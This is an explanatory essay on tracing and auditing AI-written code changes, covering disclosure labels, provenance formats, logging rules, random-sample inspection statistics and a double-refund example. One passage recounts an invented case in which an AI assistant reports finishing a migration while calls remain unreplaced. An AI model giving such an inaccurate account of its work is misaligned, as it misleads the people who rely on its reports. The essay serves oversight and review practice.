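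At a summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, about 30 kernel developers agreed to drop the requirement to label AI-assisted changes. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle, about 10%, carried the label. One maintainer there guessed that 90% of contributors now use language models. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since contributors may use a model for only some of their patches, but the label was clearly missing from a lot of AI-assisted work. Some contributors hadn't read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

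A patch to delete the rule followed the next day. Kernel maintainers had not yet merged it by 16 October, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), and the broader guidance on generated content was to remain in place. The summit suggested that contributors describe their AI use in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Ryabitsev had argued for using the cover letter in August 2025, when LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported on the first proposals for a label.

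Reviewers can learn about AI use from a cover letter before the merge, but Git doesn't normally store the letter with the code. Someone investigating a fault two years later would have to find the message in the mailing-list archive. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, complains that nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. This was already difficult under the old rule, when only 10% of changes were labelled.

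### Agent Trace

*Agent Trace* (2026) records authorship in more detail than a trailer does. It describes a common format for recording which code came from AI and which from people, along with the models used and the related conversations. Cursor, the AI code editor company, published version 0.1.0 as a request for comments in January 2026. For the refund change, Agent Trace could link the retry lines to the session in which the agent wrote them, so an investigator wouldn't have to search every session that touched the file.

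Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) explains that the proposed format is needed because Git's "blame" command doesn't show whether a person, an AI system or both modified a line. In April the consultancy rated the proposal "Assess", its category for technology worth exploring, and noted early interest from teams. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules agent among the supporters. Cognition and several of the other supporters sell coding tools, which helps adoption but isn't evidence that the format works well in an investigation.

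A shared format can't record what a tool never reported. If a developer copies code from a chat window into an editor that doesn't support Agent Trace, there will be no record that an AI wrote it. A record of who wrote the code also doesn't explain why somebody wanted it. In the Cursor forum thread *A local-first notebook for AI workflows that need an execution trail*, a developer suggests linking each trace to a separate record of the specifications, reviews and decisions behind the code, which would come much closer to the trail the shop needs.

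### How missing labels distort a review

Missing labels would matter less if they were missing at random. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, half of them with AI. Of the AI-assisted changes, 4% are faulty, compared with 2% of the others. The company's records could show any of these patterns:

| Which AI-assisted changes have a label | Faulty labelled changes | Faulty unlabelled changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
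| All 5,000 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 from careful developers, with 20 faults | 2.0% | 3.1% |

In the second row, AI-assisted changes seem about 1.4 times as likely to be faulty as the others, when the true ratio is 2. In the third, they seem safer than human ones. The numbers are invented, but kernel developers expected this kind of selection. One participant in the July discussion of simplifying the label predicted that poor AI patches would always lack it, while reasonable patches that had it would face prejudice. Another pointed out that penalising people who disclose AI use gives them a reason not to, and that maintainers can't prove AI use if somebody denies it. Someone argued in reply that deception also harms the contributor, because maintainers trust them less afterwards.

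Labels can also bias the comparison the other way. If reviewers examine labelled changes more closely, they will find more of their faults, and AI-assisted changes will look worse than they are. To avoid this, a team has to review labelled and unlabelled changes with equal care, ideally without showing reviewers the label.

Even honest contributors may disagree about when a label applies. In the discussion of Layton's proposal, one developer asked how much AI help should require a label, and contrasted a patch generated from a single prompt with one whose author had carefully reviewed the model's code. A company can avoid some of these problems by having its tools record AI use automatically. It should still treat changes without a record as "unknown" instead of "human", because automatic records can miss AI use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of the people with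 no logged AI use had opened a pull request labelled as AI-written.

### What formal rules require

Several formal rules require checks after a change or require logs, though none requires the whole trail above. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its control CM-4(2) requires an organisation to verify, after a system change, that the affected controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The "desired outcome" is meeting the system's security and privacy requirements. The organisation would have to verify that a login restriction still works after an edit, but would not have to count refunds unless it had made that part of a control.

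CM-4(2) is in the standard control sets for US federal systems where a failure would have moderate or high impact. Other organisations may follow it by choice or because a contract requires it. A separate control, CM-3, requires organisations to document and approve changes and to keep the records for a period they define.

Requirement 6.5.2 of PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, applies when an organisation completes a "significant change". The organisation must confirm that all applicable PCI DSS requirements are in place on the new or changed systems and networks, and update its documentation. The standard's examples of significant changes include major software upgrades and changes to how card data flows, so a small edit to retry code may not qualify.

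Requirement 6.5.1 is closer to an audit trail, because it covers every change to live systems within the standard's scope. The organisation must document the reason for each change, its effect on security and its approval. It must also test that the change does not harm security and have a way to return to a secure state. The shop could comply with both requirements and still pay some refunds twice, because the standard protects card data and doesn't govern whether a refund is correct.

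The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates logs of what certain AI systems do in operation:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires for a high-risk system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Mainly the provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
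| 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The duties don't apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

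Writing code is not one of the listed uses, so it doesn't by itself make most coding agents high-risk systems. A company could bring an agent under the rules by using it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating employees' performance. An agent can also edit a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, without being one. That software needs operating logs, and its provider has to describe relevant changes in the technical documentation, but Article 12 doesn't require anyone to keep the agent's session log just because the agent edited the software.

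### Private data, storage and reading time

A complete record of a change can expose sensitive data. To investigate the timeouts, the shop's agent may have read real refund records, and its session log may now contain customers' names and addresses, as well as an access key. More people can probably open that log than the original database. The shop can reduce the risk by giving the agent made-up customer records, removing secrets before saving the log and restricting who can read it.

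European data-protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it, which conflicts with keeping a trail that nobody can alter. One solution is to keep the sensitive logs in a separate store and put only their hashes in the permanent trail. While a log exists, reviewers can use its hash to check that nobody has edited it. After the log is deleted, the hash remains as a record that it existed. However, hashes don't reliably hide short pieces of information. For example, anyone who has the hash of an eight-digit order number can recover the number by trying all hundred million possibilities.

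Records can also be deleted too early. The failed Amazon project that Jacobs described went unnoticed for five months, so a company that deletes session logs after 90 days would have lost the earliest ones before anybody knew to look. The shop could keep records of payment-related changes longer than records of changes to button colours, and suspend deletion once an investigation begins.

Storing text costs very little. If each pull request has a one-megabyte session log, the roughly 500 that OpenAI's team of seven could produce in a week would need half a gigabyte. Screen recordings and detailed logs of live traffic can take up far more space, so a team might keep records of every failed refund but only a sample of the successful ones. That sample could miss most double refunds, though, because the shop's program records each one as a success.

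Reading the logs is the larger burden. One megabyte is about 170,000 words, which takes about 11 hours to read at an ordinary speed, so a week's logs would take about 5,500 hours. An investigator needs a short index for each change, with links to the relevant test results and the part of the session in which the agent wrote the disputed lines. An AI system can help find those passages, but the investigator still has to check its account against the records.

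## How to choose and inspect shipped changes

Suppose a team ships 1,000 AI-written changes a month, all with passing checks and good records. Carefully inspecting every change, at 40 minutes each, would take about four people working full time. In *Own the Outer Loop*, Osmani (2026) proposes that engineers leave the cycle of writing and testing to agents. The engineers would set the constraints, review a sample of the output, decide what evidence to keep and take responsibility for what ships. He doesn't specify how large the sample should be or how to draw it.

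### Changes to read before release

Reverting a change can't recall a payment, restore records that nobody backed up or take back a leaked file. If a mistake in a change could do that kind of harm, somebody should read the change before it goes live.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026), an account from the backup company Rewind, gives the example of a twelve-line edit that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows. This edit can lock the table and stop the whole service, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may carry almost no risk. Rewind therefore keeps a list for each repository of the files that always need a human reviewer, such as those that handle logins, encryption and approval rules. An AI system proposed the lists and people corrected them.

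Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a language model to sort pull requests into high and low risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that the model marks 93% of changes affecting data integrity as high-risk, so about 7 in 100 pass as low-risk. Vercel also has fixed rules that the model can't override, including a list of protected files. The online shop could protect its refund files the same way, but its list would have to include the shared networking code, because a retry added there also affects refunds.

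Even people who want much less human review make an exception for risky changes. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes that agents do most reviewing and that people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. *Revised rules of engineering leadership* likewise proposes automating ordinary cases and treating riskier areas separately.

A change can cause problems even if a person reviewed it before it shipped. During Vercel's trial, the only rollback linked to an incident involved a change that the model had marked as high-risk and a person had approved. The team should therefore inspect every high-consequence change again once it is live. Suppose the team ships 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are high-consequence and 900 are not.

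### Why suspicion cannot give an error rate

When time is limited, inspecting only the changes that look suspicious is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how common they are. Many projects seem to be similarly selective before merging. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects which merge some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes but only 25% of their bug fixes.

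Meta has a model that predicts which changes will cause an incident in live use. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a model did equally well on the team's 900 changes, 20 of which are faulty:

| | Changes | Faulty | Share faulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
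| Flagged | 90 | 12 | 13.3% |
| Not flagged | 810 | 8 | 1.0% |
| All | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |

Inspectors who open only the 90 flagged changes will find 12 faults. They would find the same 12 if the other 810 changes contained 80 faults instead of 8, so they cannot estimate the total from this result. A model like this is also trained on incidents that somebody noticed, so it has few examples of faults like the double refund.

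Suspicion may be an especially unreliable way to choose which agent-written changes to inspect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found only minor differences at merge time between agent pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. They cite a model that analyzes the code itself and does somewhat better. Given one change that was later modified and one that wasn't, it would rank the pair correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

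In a random sample, each of the 900 changes is equally likely to be selected, whether or not it looks suspicious. A program should draw the sample from the deployment records, since a list of merges may include changes that never went live. It should draw the sample after the changes ship, so that nobody prepares the selected ones specially. Inspectors shouldn't swap a difficult change for an easier one, because difficult changes are probably wrong more often.

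To estimate the fault rate across all 1,000 changes, the team needs to weight each group by its size. Suppose it finds 8 faults in the 100 high-consequence changes and 2 in a random sample of 60 from the other 900. Two faults in 60 suggest about 30 in 900, so the estimated total is 38 faults in 1,000 changes, or 3.8%. Combining the inspections directly would give 10 faults in 160, or 6.3%, because it gives the high-consequence changes far too much weight.

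### What 60 inspections can show

Often the sample will contain no faults at all. If a share r of changes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all sound is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Inspections without a fault | 95% upper limit on the fault rate | Hours at 40 minutes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 20 |
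| 60 | 4.9% | 40 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 100 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 199 |

Inspecting 60 changes would take one person a working week. Even if all 60 are sound, about 44 of the 900 could still be faulty. If 2% of changes were faulty, a monthly sample of 60 would contain no faults about 30% of the time (0.98^60).

Finding two faults in a sample of 60 also leaves the fault rate uncertain. The observed rate is 3.3%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%, or from 4 to 104 faulty changes among the 900. A monthly sample of this size can reveal a very high fault rate, but it can't distinguish 1% from 3%.

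The team could combine five months of samples to reach 299 inspections, but this works only if the agent, the checks and the kind of work stay much the same. It could also divide the 900 changes into groups and sample each group separately. For example, many of Rewind's pull requests are one-line updates to the version of an internal library. If a third of the team's changes were like that, about 20 of its 60 inspections would go to them. The team could inspect fewer of those and more of the others, as long as it weights each group's results by the group's size.

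Vercel published a calculation of this kind for merged code. It let 671 low-risk pull requests skip human review and reverted none of them. Phamous and colleagues report a 95% upper limit of 0.6% on the revert rate. (They used a slightly different formula; the one above would give 0.4%.) The rate of faulty changes could be higher, because a team reverts a change only after noticing a problem. If Vercel noticed and reverted only one faulty change in four, the upper limit on the rate of faulty changes would be about 2.3%.

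### Faults that inspectors miss

Inspectors also miss some faults. If they notice 70% of them, a clean sample of 60 shows only that the rate of faults they would notice is probably below 4.9%. Dividing by 0.7 gives a limit of about 7% for all faults. To get that limit below 1%, the team would need 427 clean inspections, instead of the 299 needed if inspectors caught every fault.

Nobody knows what percentage of the defects in AI-written changes inspection finds. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts a 1976 study at IBM in which formal inspection found 82% of the defects anyone found in a product. The true share must have been lower if some defects were never found. More recently, a reader's comment on LWN said that Sashiko, an AI reviewer, caught about half of the bugs when tested on merged patches that had later needed a fix. Human reviewers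 had missed all of those bugs. A team could test its own inspectors the same way by mixing in old changes with known faults, although known faults are probably easier to find than the rest.

Inspectors can report very different numbers of defects. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a round of inspections at a large technology company in which one inspector reported 112 defects and another, who had suddenly become busy with other work, reported none. They also had different code to inspect, so skill and effort don't fully explain the gap.

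Two inspectors can estimate how much they have both missed if they examine the same batch of changes separately. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 8 faults are on both lists. The second inspector found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If she found two-thirds of all the faults in the batch, her 10 imply a total of 15:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different faults (12 + 10 − 8), so about one remains. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

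The method assumes that the inspectors worked independently, that every fault they reported was real, and that they correctly matched the faults both had found. It also assumes that all faults are about equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Both inspectors will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the batch also contained five faults that neither inspector knew how to recognise, their lists would not change, but the true total would be 20. The estimate is also uncertain because the numbers are small. An overlap of 7 instead of 8 would raise it to 17.

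Inspectors with different knowledge are less likely to share blind spots. For payment code, a programmer and someone from the accounts department would probably be a better pair than two programmers.

### Inspecting the refund change

An inspector should first work out what the change was supposed to achieve, without reading the agent's summary. Osmani cites a Wharton study in which nearly three-quarters of people accepted an AI system's answer when it was wrong, and felt more confident than they would have without it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research linking the characteristics of agents' pull request descriptions to how reviewers engage and whether the changes get merged.

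*The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* proposes giving a reviewer the code and the written plan before any explanation from the author. In its invented example, an AI assistant moves a company off an old payments interface and reports that it has replaced every call. A second assistant, which hasn't seen the first one's notes, makes its own list and finds more calls in generated code. That review happens before merging, but the same order makes sense after a change ships.

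For the refund change, the inspector reads the manager's original message and writes down two requirements: customers owed a refund receive it, and nobody receives it twice. She also considers what has gone wrong before. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that a coding agent knows nothing about a team's past incidents or about operating conditions that aren't written in the repository. If the provider was slow to confirm payments last winter, the inspector may remember it.

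Next, she checks the deployment records to confirm what was live. They show which package the servers ran, how long the servers waited for the provider and what else shipped at the same time. Here she would discover a second layer of retries from another pull request, which she would miss if she read only the agent's edit.

She then tries the behaviour in a copy of the live system with a simulated payment provider. She chooses the cases from her two requirements instead of the agent's tests:

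- The provider pays and answers promptly.
- The provider never receives the request.
- The provider refuses the refund.
- The provider pays but answers after eleven seconds.

After each case, she counts the payments at the provider. The last case produces at least two.

The inspector next looks for side effects elsewhere. North says Rewind's AI reviewers all work from one question: what would users see break if the change were wrong? In the shop, retries could send customers several confirmation emails or overload a provider that is already slow. The inspector also looks for other parts of the program that use the edited code, such as the part that pays suppliers.

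The test shows that double refunds can happen, but she still needs to find out whether they did. *How to Kill the Code Review* (Jain, 2026), a talk by the co-founder of a company that sells code-verification software, proposes comparing stored records from before and after a payment. The write-up's example requires exactly one new payment for the right order and amount. The shop would have to use the provider's records, because its own database shows a single refund marked "complete". Grouping all the provider's payments since the deployment by order would show every customer who received more than one.

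Finally, the inspector decides whether to keep, amend or revert the change. She would keep it if it met both requirements, and amend it if the problem was small enough to wait for a correction. Here the shop is still losing money, so she reverts it. Some refunds will fail again, but the shop can pay those later, whereas it may never recover duplicate refunds. The programmers can then add an idempotency key and test how the code handles a late answer before they release the retry again.

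A revert doesn't repair everything. The accounts department still needs the list of overpaid customers, and somebody has to check for retries that are already waiting to run. Reverting can also do harm, for instance if the new version has stored data in a format the old one can't read. In that case, a quick fix is safer.

Some inspections will end without a clear answer, as most manual inspections of patches did in the SWE-bench audit described earlier. The team should count these separately. If 2 of 60 changes are wrong and 3 are undecided, the error rate in the sample is between 3.3% and 8.3%. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* recommends that each unresolved finding have an owner and a note of the evidence that would settle it.

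### Gradual release and live monitoring

An inspection may happen weeks after a change ships, so a team also needs a way to limit damage in the meantime. One method is gradual release, in which the team first gives the new version to a small share of servers or users and compares them with the rest. If the measurements stay within their limits, the team extends the release. Otherwise, it restores the old version. Adams and colleagues describe this as normal practice at Meta. Another method is a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for chosen users without a new deployment.

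A short trial can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the retry would cause 4 double refunds a day across the whole shop. If 5% of the servers run it for one day, the expected number is 0.2, so there is about an 82% chance that no double refund happens during the trial. The shop would need to run it on those servers for 15 days, with 3 double refunds expected, to have a 95% chance of at least one. (The sampling table follows the same rule, since 299 inspections at a rate of 1% would also be expected to contain about 3 faults.)

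Monitoring reveals a fault only if someone chose a measurement that the fault affects, and the shop measured only failed refunds. Limiting the total refunded per order to what the customer paid would catch many different faults, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Monitoring is also weak when harm takes time to appear. A mistake in a month-end report won't show up during a three-day rollout. Comparing the two groups of servers can also fail if they share a database. When the new version writes bad records there, it harms customers on the old version too, and both groups look equally bad.

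A team should decide in advance what would make it stop. Vercel planned to end its trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1% (three times its normal rate), if rollbacks rose above a set number, or if engineers turned against the trial. Setting these limits early makes it harder to excuse a bad result later. The revert limit was fairly loose for low-risk changes, though, since Vercel reverted only 0.4% of the low-risk changes that people reviewed during the trial.

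### Evidence on delayed review

Inspecting code after accepting it is an old idea. *Commit-then-Review 1998*, a slide about the Apache web server project, describes developers committing changes first and reviewing them later from the logs, partly because reviews didn't fit people's working hours. According to *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), most projects have since gone back to reviewing first, although experienced teams often complain about the wait. The switch back doesn't show that the later reviews missed faults.

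Large organisations have also run automated tests after submission instead of checking every change before it lands. *Who Approved This?* (2026) says that Anthropic has engineered around the burden of pre-submission checks to handle the volume of changes that agents produce. These measures mostly change when checks run, so they provide little evidence about what people would find by inspecting shipped code.

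Late inspection can find serious problems that earlier checks missed. The best evidence is from before coding agents were common, at the company that Yang and colleagues studied. In seven rounds between 2019 and 2021, experts from other divisions inspected about 2.5 million lines of code. The code was supposed to have already passed review and testing, and some of it was in live use. The experts reported 527 major defects, and their findings of all severities included 193 logic faults and 386 security vulnerabilities.

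Those numbers don't measure the company's overall fault rate, because managers chose what to inspect and sometimes picked projects known to cause problems. The sample also included some unfinished code. The inspectors had only about two weeks, on top of their normal jobs, and one of them finished only a fifth of his 50,000 lines. Others concentrated on style to avoid arguments with the divisions they were judging. A team that wants useful inspections should give people time for them and discuss the code without naming its authors.

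Meta's evidence is more recent and covers far more changes. Its RADAR system uses fixed rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer to decide which changes can ship without waiting for human review. Some human-written changes ship as soon as they pass and get a human review afterwards. Among the 535,000 changes that RADAR reviewed, the revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate was a fiftieth. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer problems regardless of how they're reviewed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this, and that reverts and incidents don't capture every kind of harm. They don't report what the delayed human reviews found, which would be the most useful result here.

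Rewind plans to read a sample of its AI reviewer's comments each quarter, but North had only two weeks of results to report, one of them from a trial in which the reviewer's verdicts had no effect. No team seems to have published a fault rate from a random sample of its shipped AI changes. The argument for random sampling is therefore statistical, with little practical evidence yet of how many faults it would find or what it would cost.

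### From a finding to a check

A later essay, *Agentic Code Quality* (Osmani, 2026), proposes that people downstream step in only when an automated guardrail breaks. The refund change broke no guardrail, so under that rule nobody would have looked at it until the accountant noticed the missing money. Once an inspector finds such a fault, however, a new guardrail can often keep it from recurring.

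Jain proposes that teams keep a register of problems reviewers repeatedly find, starting with the team's last 1,000 review comments, and turn those problems into automatic checks. Similarly, after a round of inspections at the company Yang and colleagues studied, participants discuss whether analysis tools could have found the defects. The company also planned to add the most common defects to its coding standards.

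For the refund fault, the shop would add the missing test for a late confirmation. It should run the test on the faulty code first, to confirm that it fails, and then on the corrected code. It should also search the program for other payments with an unsafe retry. The limit on refunds per order would be a second, live check in case the test misses something.

A new check can reject good changes too. Before making it compulsory, the team can run it on changes that inspectors have already judged correct and see how many fail. The team should also be careful about switching off warnings that seem like noise. At Rewind, a decision to suppress a type of finding expires after 90 days unless somebody justifies it again.

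The team has to keep inspecting random changes after it adds the check. Suppose 18 of the 900 changes are faulty and 6 of those involve unsafe retries. Even with a perfect check for unsafe retries, the other 12 would still pass every check. An update to the agent's model could also introduce mistakes the team has never seen.

Each new check also makes earlier samples less relevant, because they came from a process the team has since changed. A team that adds checks every month will never collect 299 inspections under identical conditions. It can keep a running estimate over the past year, but that estimate will be too rough to show whether one check helped. At 60 inspections a month, a year's sample would contain about 14 faults at the old rate of 18 in 900 and about 10 at the new rate of 12 in 900. That difference could easily be due to chance. The team can judge the new check more directly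 by inspecting the changes that the check rejects, and use the random sample to look for faults that no check covers yet.
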